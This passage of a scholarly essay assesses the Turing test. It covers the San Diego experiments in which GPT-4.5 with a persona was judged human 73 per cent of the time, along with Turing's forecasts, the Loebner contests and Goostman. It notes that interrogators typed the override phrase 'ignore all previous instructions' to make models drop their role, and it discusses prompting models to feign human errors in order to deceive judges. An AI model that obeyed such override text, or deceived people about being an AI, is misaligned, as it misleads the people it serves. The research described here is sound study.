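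His parable has lasted better, although it is not an objection to what Turing claimed. Turing had already admitted that machines might think in ways that would fail his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the charge of chauvinism beside the point, since Turing said only that a machine's ability to converse with us gives good grounds for attributing intelligence to it. It gives its own example of a machine that might fail, one that refuses to lie on moral grounds, because the interrogator could just ask whether it was a machine.

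French's point does limit what we can learn from a failure. Suppose, in the invented example above, that most intelligent machines are so unlike people that only 5 per cent of intelligent machines would pass, and that 1 per cent of unintelligent ones would. When a machine fails, the chance that it is intelligent then falls only from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent.

### Human or merely average

Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California San Diego, has reached a conclusion like French's, but for a different reason. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports his view that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. In his experiment with Cameron Jones, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular human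 character, and 36 per cent of the time when it was not.

The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the difference between these figures supports Bergen, but it does not show that intelligence played no part in the result. Playing a character convincingly for several minutes is an intellectual achievement, and Sterrett thought impersonation was an especially good sign of intelligence. Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

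What the test measures has changed, because it depends on how machines usually fail. Interrogators caught early chatbots by asking anything that required understanding, so a better programme had to understand more. They can now catch a model because it knows too much or writes too well, so its developers can improve its score by making it less helpful. Turing foresaw this for arithmetic in 1950, when he expected the machine to make mistakes on purpose.

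Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing had a still narrower target, average human intelligence, which includes average mistakes. He cites Turing's reported remark at Bell Laboratories in 1943 that he was not interested in a powerful brain but only in "a *mediocre* brain", something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. Kabbach calls modelling ordinary minds artificial intelligence, and trying to produce exceptional and correct behaviour "artificial smartness". He puts ChatGPT in the second group and predicts that such models are unlikely to pass the test, because few customers want a machine that makes spelling mistakes.

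People have also failed the Turing test by seeming to know too much. In the first Loebner Prize contest, a Turing-style competition held in Boston in 1991, judges repeatedly took a woman for a computer because of her knowledge of Shakespeare.

Kabbach's forecast was wrong about what the models could do, but the San Diego result partly confirms his explanation. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 did much worse than chance, and the instructions that made it write like an ordinary person more than doubled its win rate. Kabbach had allowed for this when he wrote that developers could train a model to make the right sort of mistakes if they had a reason to.

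The argument is weaker as an interpretation of Turing. The word "average" in the *Mind* paper describes the interrogator, not the human player. Turing required only that the other player be a man, so an experimenter could choose a poet or a professor of mathematics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that such choices make the machine's task harder or easier. The test compares the machine with the human player, so it measures average intelligence only when that player is average.

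Kabbach also argues that the "average interrogator" is a statistical abstraction, the combined verdict of many people, rather than a typical individual. He compares this to the way astronomers average several measurements of a star to cancel out errors. Averaging removes the quirks of individual interrogators, but not an error they all share, such as a belief that only humans misspell words.

### The machines Turing envisioned

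If the test is evidence, other evidence can count too. In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which four researchers at UC San Diego answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the machines Turing had envisioned 75 years earlier had "finally arrived".

They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that no sharp line separates systems that have it from systems that lack it, but think it is enough to work with clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which do not. The four authors argue that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that no single test decides the matter. They want machines to be judged by the same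 standard.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that the authors consider. The first, which they name after the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. The authors judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. The mathematics that AI systems produced in October and November 2026 would now be evidence at the third level.

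They also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of working, or abilities beyond ours. To critics who say it requires a body, they answer that we would attribute intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio. To those who say it requires goals of one's own, they give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately but only when asked.

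The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous, says that we infer intelligence from behaviour by inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. He argues that such an inference must take account of everything we know. A quick look is normally enough to tell that a fruit in a grocery is real, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. Similarly, we know that other people have human brains and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so the same sentence may be good evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person and poor evidence when it comes from a language model.

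Maudlin is right about the method, and Chen and colleagues' demand for equal treatment is too simple if it means ignoring where a system came from. But Maudlin goes too far in saying that the inference fails for present machines. Because a model is trained on human text, its fluent conversation could be explained as reproducing patterns in what people have written. That explains a correct proof that nobody had written before much less well. Similarly, a shopper who suspects that a fruit is an imitation can cut it open, taste it and plant the seeds. If it keeps passing such tests, at some point imitation is no longer the better explanation.

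Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) wrote the main published reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a letter to *Nature*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible and reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of replacing this with success on tests. Developers can train a system for a particular test, and a chatbot can exploit its judges' gullibility, as they say Eugene Goostman did. A system may also do well on a test but badly in slightly different conditions outside it.

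They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had not seen before, although nobody would credit pigeons with flexible reasoning. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

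Their best evidence is the comparison of news judgements, which shows an important difference that a count of correct answers would hide. Other parts of the reply are weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but even a very intelligent system might add little if businesses were slow to use it. They also dismiss AI proofs of open problems as mostly rapid recombination of existing techniques, and say that models depend on people to formulate, evaluate and correct their work. The results of October 2026 have made much of this out of date, since most of them came from a single prompt.

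The two sides are closer on method than they appear. Marcus and his co-authors criticise judging intelligence by behaviour, but people can also establish reliability, transfer to new situations and good judgement under uncertainty only by watching what a system does. Their real objection is that the behaviour Chen and colleagues cite is too narrow. Moor could accept that objection, and researchers can answer it with harder and less familiar tests.

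Part of the dispute is about the word "general". *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and suggests that the question itself is the bigger problem. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it a bias when critics include tasks that require a body. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have shared Chen and colleagues' starting point, since Turing had an exact notion of a universal computer but never said that intelligence was universal in that way. Nobody thought the Manchester machine was intelligent, although it was universal apart from its limited storage.

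*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea that general intelligence is a single capacity. It describes AI systems as having superhuman ability in some areas while making errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same area. If that is correct, whether a system has general intelligence depends on which abilities we count and how much weight we give them. Two people could then agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the system is generally intelligent. Turing had hoped to avoid this sort of argument over words by proposing a game.

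## Whether Turing's predictions came true

In the *Mind* paper, Turing made two predictions for about the year 2000. The first was that people would be able to programme computers with about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game so well that, after questioning the players for five minutes, an average interrogator would identify them correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The second was that the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

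Either prediction could come true without the other. Machines might fool people who still denied that machines think, or people might get used to talking about machines as thinking for some reason other than being fooled.

Turing described both beliefs as conjectures. He saw no harm in publishing a conjecture as long as readers could tell it from a proved fact, and he thought conjectures useful because they suggest lines of research. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting for the end of the century and doing the experiment.

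### Fifty years or a hundred

Two years later Turing gave a much longer estimate. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion first broadcast by the BBC on 14 January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the game with, in Max Newman's words, "no questions barred". Diane Proudfoot, who quotes Turing's estimate in *IEEE Spectrum*, therefore calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century.

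She is right that Turing forecast only partial success in 1950, because an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time is still right more than twice as often as wrong. But the two estimates are hard to reconcile. The interrogator of 1950 could already ask about almost anything, and a machine that wins three games in ten surely stands some chance. In 1952 Turing may have been thinking of questioning that lasted much longer than five minutes. He may also have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 thought he did not seem keen to talk along the lines of the *Mind* paper, and suspected that an unfavourable reaction to it had made him "excessively cautious".

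Taken at face value, the estimates give a date of about 2000 for a modest performance and 2052 or later for a serious one.

### The Loebner contests

Chatbots had competed in a Turing-style contest since 1991, when the American businessman Hugh Loebner began offering an annual prize. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, PC Therapist, a programme by Joseph Weintraub, won the first three contests. In the 1991 contest each player could discuss only one topic. Weintraub's was "whimsical conversation", which made almost any reply acceptable, and half of the ten judges took his programme for a person. In the game Turing's forecast described, by contrast, the interrogator can change the subject at any moment.

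Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought the Loebner Prize contest was an embarrassment. In 1995 he urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and spare everyone an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". He offered 100 dollars to anyone who could get Loebner to do so. Loebner replied that the contest would end when a programme won the grand prize, so Minsky's offer made him a co-sponsor.

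The contests became better tests once the organisers stopped restricting topics, but the programs did badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed the entrants of the 1990s as machines. James Moor concluded in 2001 that the 2000 contest had disconfirmed Turing's forecast.

Moor's verdict was correct, and Turing's first forecast was false at its date. The leading researchers did not enter these contests, and Gonçalves notes that McCarthy and Minsky never contemplated running practical Turing tests. One could therefore object that the contests tested the wrong machines, since Turing's forecast was about what people would be able to programme. However, no laboratory in 2000 had a much better conversational program than those entered, and the language models of the time could not stay coherent for a paragraph.

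### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, was the first machine to pass the Turing test. After five-minute conversations, 33 per cent of the judges thought it was human, so the judges were right about 67 per cent of the time. This result met Turing's forecast that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, but 14 years later than he predicted.

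The announcement rested on the verdicts of ten judges out of only 30. With so small a sample, the programme's true success rate could easily have been anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. Two years earlier, in a similar contest at Bletchley Park, the same programme had convinced 29 per cent of its judges. A chatbot that fools about 30 per cent of people will sooner or later score above 30 per cent if it enters enough contests.

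The disguise also helped Goostman a great deal. A judge who asked about a poem or the news and received a muddled answer learned very little, because a boy writing in a second language might have given one too. The disguise was within the rules. Turing said in 1952 that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", and IEEE Spectrum points out that this allows it to pretend to be a foreigner. But because the disguise excused most failures, success was much less informative. Proudfoot denies that Goostman passed the test. At most, it may have reached the figure in the forecast.

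### The San Diego experiments

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released much better evidence, which a journal published in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They had 284 people play the game: 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator had two chats open side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and could send each player one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not expose it. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to say which player was human, how confident they were, and why. The two groups played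 1,023 games. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two prompts (written instructions given to a model before the conversation begins). The basic prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had only the basic prompt.

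Jones and Bergen report win rates. Turing forecast how often the interrogator would be right, which is 100 percent minus the win rate.

| Machine | Win rate | Interrogators right, all games | Students right | Prolific users right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa, persona | 56% | 44% | 55% | 35% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 38% | 62% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | 72% | 58% |
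| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% | 83% | 75% |

Both models succeeded by the forecast's 70 per cent standard, by a wide margin with a persona and also without one when the two groups are combined. The students' accuracy against the models without a persona was slightly above 70 per cent, but they played only 53 such games against LLaMa and 65 against GPT-4.5, too few to show that their true accuracy was above that level.

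The 50 per cent expected from guessing is a harder standard. With a persona, GPT-4.5 clearly beat it in both groups, while LLaMa beat it among the Prolific users but was indistinguishable from chance among the students. Without a persona, both models failed with the students, who identified the human much more often than expected by chance. The Prolific users did not do significantly better than chance against these models, but this is weak evidence that they were guessing. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games with them, which is consistent with a true win rate between about 32 and 53 per cent.

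GPT-4.5 without a persona therefore did what Turing forecast but did not pass by the stricter standard.

### What the interrogators noticed

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. If they could not distinguish it from a person, they should have chosen it about half the time. They evidently noticed a difference but took it for a sign of humanity. Someone who learnt this could have reversed every verdict and been right 73 per cent of the time. The participants could not learn this because nobody told them after each round whether they had been right.

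Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. People also differ in how well they match it, so one human player might regularly beat another. They suggest that the human players might have done as well as the model if asked to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Turing's forecast sets only an upper limit on the interrogator's success, so a machine still meets it if interrogators choose it as the human more often than they choose the real person.

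The interrogators' expectations also explain ELIZA's results. Among the Prolific users, interrogators facing ELIZA were right in 73 per cent of games, so a 1960s programme came within three points of Turing's forecast and did about as well as GPT-4o. Some interrogators may have been careless, but many who took ELIZA for the human had a reason. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". They expected AI to be polite, as modern chatbots are, and ELIZA was not. A judge at a Loebner contest in 2000 would have had no such expectation. How hard it is to reach 70 per cent therefore depends on when the interrogators live, which Turing did not allow for when he wrote of an "average" interrogator.

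The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense words, or typed an order like "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model abandon its role. Few people tried either, and it is not clear whether the methods themselves worked or better interrogators happened to choose them. The students did better than the Prolific users with almost every approach. They may have been helped by what they had in common with the human players, such as knowing where people eat lunch on campus.

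### Fifteen minutes, and other models

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific users and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They tested GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then. Both language models used the persona. A typical conversation with each player was 22 messages long.

GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games, or 59 per cent, and LLaMa won 84 of 151, or 56 per cent. ELIZA won only 16 of 95, or 17 per cent. The extra time seems to have helped the interrogators against ELIZA, which had won 27 per cent of its shorter games with Prolific users. It may have helped a little against LLaMa, which had won 65 per cent. But the interrogators still did no better than chance against either language model. GPT-5's advantage over the human players was only just statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that it did at least as well as they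 did.

Before these experiments, machines had done much worse under the same arrangement. Jones and Bergen cite two three-party tests of older language models in which interrogators detected the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Interrogators facing a 2023 model could apparently still identify the machine reliably, though Turing had expected them to lose that ability by 2000.

Small models may still be fairly easy to tell apart from people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in group chats of four. After three minutes, everyone, including the models, had to say which of the others were human. The 17 human participants wrote about five words per message, and the models wrote more than three times as many. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the models.

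Di Maio and colleagues report that the human judges were 72 per cent accurate. This figure is not comparable with Turing's, though the two are close, because the game was different, 13 of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, and the researchers describe the measure in two ways. In one place they count an answer as correct only if it names all the humans in the room and nobody else, and in another the figure is for how accurately judges labelled individual players. The experiment also used models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, against LLaMa's 405 billion, so it provides little evidence of what the best models can do. The San Diego results now provide little evidence of this either, since GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models.

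Turing forecast when such a programme would become possible, so the relevant date is July 2024, when Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B. On this evidence his fifty years should have been about 74, unless an earlier model could have done it with the right prompt. His 1952 estimate was too late. The San Diego interrogators could type whatever they liked, and the machines stood a very good chance of passing as human some 28 years before 2052, the earliest date he gave.

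That second verdict is less certain. If Turing meant that a machine would need a hundred years to survive hours of questioning by determined people, fifteen minutes of mostly small talk does not prove him wrong. Jones and Bergen propose longer games, experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Any of these might bring the interrogators' accuracy back up.

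### Whether a persona is coaching

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but it seems to break a rule that Gonçalves finds in Turing, that machines should not be built specifically to pass. His *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* relies on a sentence from page 459 of the *Mind* paper, where Turing wrote that if people prepare a machine for the game by teaching it, "human fallibility" is likely to be "omitted in a rather natural way", without special "coaching".

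The sentence is puzzling, because in the next one Turing explains why a taught machine would be fallible, saying that learnt processes never produce completely certain results. Gonçalves takes him to mean that the teacher can omit fallibility from the lessons, since the machine will acquire it anyway. "Omitted" may also be a misprint for "imitated". On either reading, Turing expected human weaknesses to come from learning, whereas the San Diego models needed someone to tell them how to behave. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would, and that the persona brought this out.

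But Turing wrote that coaching would be unnecessary; he did not forbid it. In the same place he asked the reader to reconcile his remark with "the point of view on pp. 24, 25". The paper begins on page 433 of the journal, so those numbers must be left over from his typescript. Another leftover reference places Jefferson's statement about the sonnet on page 21, and in print the statement begins on page 445. Adding the same 424 pages turns pages 24 and 25 into 448 and 449.

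On page 448, Turing has the machine make mistakes in arithmetic "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". A programmer puts these mistakes in on purpose, which is very close to what the persona prompt does. Turing saw that he had described two different sources of human error, and he left both in the paper. Since he also allowed "all sorts of tricks" in 1952, it is very hard to argue that his rules exclude a persona.

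Gonçalves also cites Turing's warning about "a gross form of cheating", which he attributes to the talk "Can digital computers think?". The warning comes from a different 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", and concerns teachers who decide on a machine's structure beforehand. A prompt does not change the model's structure and is more like telling an actor which part to play.

Jones and Bergen also defend the persona by arguing that every machine needs some instructions, and that ELIZA consists of little else. They add that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by saying that it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt, and it would be strange if that changed the verdict. These are good replies, but they do not show that the models deserve all the credit. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts with seven models before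 settling on the persona, so people helped find out what would seem human.

This affects how one judges the models but matters very little for the forecast. Turing predicted that people would be able "to programme computers" to play the game well, and writing a prompt is a way of programming a language model. Even excluding every game with a persona, interrogators were right 62 and 64 per cent of the time, which is within Turing's limit.

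### A billion binary digits

Turing's estimate of the storage needed was less accurate than his estimate of the date. Developers usually store each of LLaMa's 405 billion parameters as 16 binary digits, so the model takes up about 6.5 trillion digits, or roughly 6,500 times Turing's billion. Engineers can compress a model to about four digits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality, but LLaMa would still take up about 1,600 times Turing's figure. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5.

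Turing based his figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10 billion to a million billion digits. He leaned toward the lower values, and believed that people use only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking and most of the rest for remembering what they have seen. He therefore wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion digits to play satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion. LLaMa's size is well within the range of estimates he quoted for the whole brain.

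He was also too hopeful about speed. He thought the machines probably did not need to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. LLaMa needs about 810 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At a thousand operations a second, somewhat faster than the Manchester computer, that would take nearly 26 years.

These results don't prove that the task requires so much storage. Jones and Bergen were not looking for the smallest machine that could play well, and a much smaller one might have done so with the same prompt. But even the smallest models in the Turing Hotel were more than a hundred times the size Turing allowed. The only programmes that have come near his 70 per cent with less than a billion digits are ones like ELIZA and Goostman, which rely on evasion. If one of them reached that figure with careless enough interrogators,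 it would meet the literal terms of the forecast, including the storage limit, but it would not be the kind of machine Turing described in the last part of his paper.

### Speaking of machines thinking

Turing's second prediction was about what people say and believe, so a Gallup poll would be a good way to check it, even though he found the idea of using one to answer his original question absurd. The poll would have to ask about thinking. Polls on whether AI is conscious do not settle the matter, because a person may believe that a computer thinks but feels nothing. Polls on what AI will be able to do in ten years do not settle it either.

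Opinion in Turing's time was largely against him. The BBC estimated that about 100,000 people heard the 1952 discussion. Some of them sent in objections that he had already answered in *Mind*. IEEE Spectrum quotes one listener who called thinking "the God-given prerogative of man", and another who said a computer would only ever be "a cleverly constructed mass of metal".

The use of words has changed since then. Companies sell language models with a "thinking" mode, and the word appears on the screen while the user waits for an answer. Few people object, but people did not object in the 1990s either when someone said that a chess computer was thinking about its move, because the remark could be taken figuratively, like saying that a car doesn't want to start. Turing's prediction is fulfilled only if someone can say that a machine is thinking, and mean it literally, without expecting to be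 contradicted.

Turing predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Among educated people this has not happened, and anyone who states in a philosophy journal today that language models think should expect to be contradicted. The objections to Chen and colleagues' article in *Nature* are imperfect evidence of this, since the article claims human-level general intelligence, which is a much larger claim than thinking, and one can reject it while accepting that machines think. But Tim Maudlin's objection would also count against the smaller claim.

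The San Diego experiments provide some indirect evidence about public opinion. The interrogators seldom set tasks like the sonnet, sum and chess move that Turing's imaginary interrogator asked for, and they explained their verdicts by citing tone, typing errors and personality. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer regard logic and calculation as marks of humanity because computers have become so good at them. In this respect public opinion has changed a lot since 1950, when readers needed persuading that a machine could do any of these things.

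Educated opinion about machine thinking may not have moved in the direction Turing expected. Gonçalves describes the AI effect, in which people assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine performs it, and then decide that it did not. Such people could grant that machines do sums, play chess and write sonnets, and conclude only that none of these had ever required thought. The questions interrogators ask in Turing's test cannot show whether people have come to accept that machines think or have stopped believing that such tasks require thought.

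Gonçalves also thinks that Turing chose average people as interrogators so that success in the game would mark a change in how the public saw machines. The two predictions would then describe a single event. The results of 2025 and 2026 count against this, at least so far, because the machines won their games before educated opinion had settled. There is also reason to expect one to happen without the other, because an interrogator who picks GPT-4.5 as the human believes she has been talking to a person, and so has not decided that a machine can think.

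## Whether the test was a thought experiment

The Loebner contests and the San Diego experiments treated the imitation game as something for people to play. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, concluded instead that Turing can only have proposed it as a thought experiment. Gonçalves has since joked that if AI were quantum physics, people would by now have killed several of Schrödinger's cats. The joke refers to a thought experiment from 1935, in which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a box with a device that might or might not poison it. He wanted to expose an oddity in quantum theory, and using a real cat would not have strengthened the point.

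In a thought experiment, someone imagines a situation and works out what would follow from it without setting it up. Galileo used one against the belief that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If the belief is true, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Galileo could show this contradiction without dropping any stones.

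A thought experiment can show that a belief contradicts itself, whereas dropping stones shows only how those stones fell. It can also use a case that nobody could ever produce. Block's look-up table machine would not fit in the universe, yet it still counts against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. However, a thought experiment cannot normally show whether something we can imagine will ever happen. Without anyone playing it, the imitation game might show that people have no good reason to judge a machine's answers differently from a person's, but it could not show that a computer will ever give such answers.

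### Mach's falling stone

Part of the case for a thought experiment rests on the word "imaginable". On page 436, Turing told a hypothetical reader who wanted to try the experiment straight away that he was asking about "imaginable computers". But the word describes the computers, not the game. Turing did not say that nobody should run a trial, and he called this reply "only the short answer". The enlarged computer on page 442 is one that somebody might build.

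Turing also left out much of what an experimenter would need to know. Gonçalves points out that Turing never said how many interrogators there should be, and Turing wrote that he would not investigate the theory of the game. These gaps would be as natural in a proposal for a real experiment fifty years away as in a thought experiment, since nobody in 1950 needed a detailed procedure for testing a machine with thousands of times the Manchester computer's storage.

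The most original part of Gonçalves's argument concerns Turing's changes to the game. In an 1897 essay, the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach called variation "the basic method of thought experiments". The thinker changes the conditions, gradually if possible, and considers whether the result would change too. Mach's example was a stone that falls to the ground. If we imagine it higher and higher, even as far away as the Moon, we have no reason to expect it to suddenly lose its tendency to fall. Big stones fall like small ones, so the Moon itself must tend to fall towards the Earth. Extending the everyday case in this way leads to the idea of universal gravitation.

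Gonçalves finds the same method in Turing's four pairings of players and in his changes to the machine's storage, speed and programme. He thinks every version tests whether A can imitate what people expect of B's kind well enough to deceive C, despite the physical differences between A and B. A man can sometimes pass for a woman in writing, and a digital computer can pass for any other discrete-state machine. Anyone who accepts these cases then has to explain why a physical difference must prevent a computer from passing for a man.

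The comparison with Mach is helpful but loose. A stone can move up a scale of height in small steps, but Turing's players do not form a scale. A man who imitates a woman has a human brain, so Jefferson could have accepted that case and still rejected the machine.

Turing reasoned more like Mach elsewhere. In his 1948 report he wrote that machinery can imitate any small part of a man, and he imagined replacing all the parts this way, though he thought this far too slow a way to build a thinking machine. In a 1951 letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves reproduces, Turing wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He thought the difference was "largely a quantitative matter", and that a successful machine would be "another species of the thinking genus" rather than a man.

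Even if Turing used Mach's method, this would not show that he had only a thought experiment in mind. Mach held that physical experiments also work by variation, and that thought experiments often prepare the way for physical ones.

### Chess, conversation and the tortoise

Gonçalves also argues that Turing designed the game to include concessions to his critics. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* cites the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that an imaginary experiment used to argue against an opponent should be idealised only in ways the opponent could accept. On this reading, both the conversation and the second player were concessions.

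Until 1949 Turing's usual example of machine intelligence was chess. In his 1948 report he thought that learning languages would be a machine's most impressive achievement, because it was "the most human of these activities", but he feared that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. In 1949 Jefferson argued that speech marks the great leap from the highest animals to man, and quoted Descartes's remark that a parrot repeats only what it has been taught. Gonçalves reports that Turing marked this passage in his copy. Turing's remark in the *Mind* paper about learning "parrot fashion" may echo it.

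This is good evidence that Jefferson influenced the choice of conversation. The evidence for Polanyi's influence is weaker. Polanyi dismissed chess on the grounds that a machine can carry out any art whose rules people can specify, but he did so in a book published in 1958. According to Gonçalves, the notes of the October 1949 seminar record a more general contrast between the rules of a logical system and the rules that determine our own behaviour. Polanyi may well have applied this to chess at the time. However, Turing still recommended trying chess as a starting point for research on the last page of the *Mind* paper.

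The second player may come from Jefferson's passage about a mechanical tortoise. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist, had built small electrical tortoises that responded to their surroundings. Jefferson granted that such a machine might seem to dislike bright light, cold and damp, and that a good demonstrator might persuade credulous people that it was a real tortoise. But he imagined that another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves suggests that this passage gave Turing the idea of setting a genuine member of a kind beside an impostor. Gonçalves also suggests that Turing began with a man pretending to be a woman as an ironic reply to Jefferson's remark that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that are often inexplicable.

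The suggestion explains why a paper about computers opens with a game about gender. But the *Mind* paper never mentions the tortoises, and the two situations do not match very well, because Jefferson's real tortoise detects the fake, which makes its role closer to the interrogator's than to player B's. Gonçalves adds that the control player appears only in the 1950 version of the game, which is true if it means a player questioned alongside the machine. However, Turing had described a chess game in 1948, a year before Jefferson's lecture, in which the judge might face a human opponent instead of the machine. Turing therefore did not need Jefferson for the idea of comparing a machine with a person, though Jefferson may have suggested the gender theme.

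The critics' influence explains the form of the game, but it does not settle whether Turing expected anyone to play it. A test designed to satisfy sceptics can still be meant to be carried out.

### Waiting for the end of the century

Gonçalves counts five places where the *Mind* paper calls the test an "experiment", but two of them, on page 457, are about Turing's attempts to teach a child machine. The other three refer to the game. The imaginary reader on page 436 wants to try the experiment immediately, and the word appears twice on page 455.

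At the beginning of his paper's sixth section, Turing stated his view and gave a forecast in figures. On page 455 he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for that view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". He then asked what steps people should take "now if the experiment is to be successful", and discussed storage, programming and the education of a child machine. This is very hard to read as anything but a plan for a real trial.

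Gonçalves offers other readings of this passage. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, he describes the experiment as an image of the change Turing expected in how people talk about machines. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, he says that "doing the experiment" is best understood as making a learning machine that could answer unrestricted questions as if it were taking part in one of the games. Turing did want people to build such a machine, but he described this as preparation for the experiment, so it cannot be the whole experiment.

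The chess game of 1948 also counts against reading the test as purely imaginary, since Turing was describing a tidier version of an experiment he had really done. Gonçalves notes that in the same report Turing put more faith in another way of persuading critics, "the actual production of the machines". The two methods are compatible, because the machines would have to exist before anyone could test them.

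Turing's telepathy-proof room and his worry about careless jurors would also matter more in a real trial than in a thought experiment, which could stipulate that nobody reads minds and that every juror pays attention. These details don't prove that he expected a real trial, since people can also refine an imaginary case.

Copeland thinks Turing was recommending "a satisfactory real-world test", and so treats the man-woman game as a way of scoring that test. Proudfoot also regards the game as usable. Both are right that Turing designed a test people could carry out. Their reading can be right even if Turing did not think that a trial was useful in 1950, or that every contest held in his name would be a good one.

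### Persuasion and the skin of an onion

Robin Gandy, who became Turing's literary executor, wrote that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". In the same recollection, which Copeland quotes at length, Gandy said that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, unlike his mathematical papers. He remembered Turing reading passages aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle.

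The contrast with "calculating engines" is Gandy's wording and does not appear in the *Mind* paper. He published these recollections in 1996, 46 years after the paper. They are valuable evidence of Turing's mood, because Gandy was there when Turing read the passages aloud. But Turing's giggling at his own jokes about strawberries and cream does not mean he doubted his argument. Gandy's statement about Turing's purpose also deserves weight, but it is a friend's summary, and "propaganda" may be Gandy's own word too.

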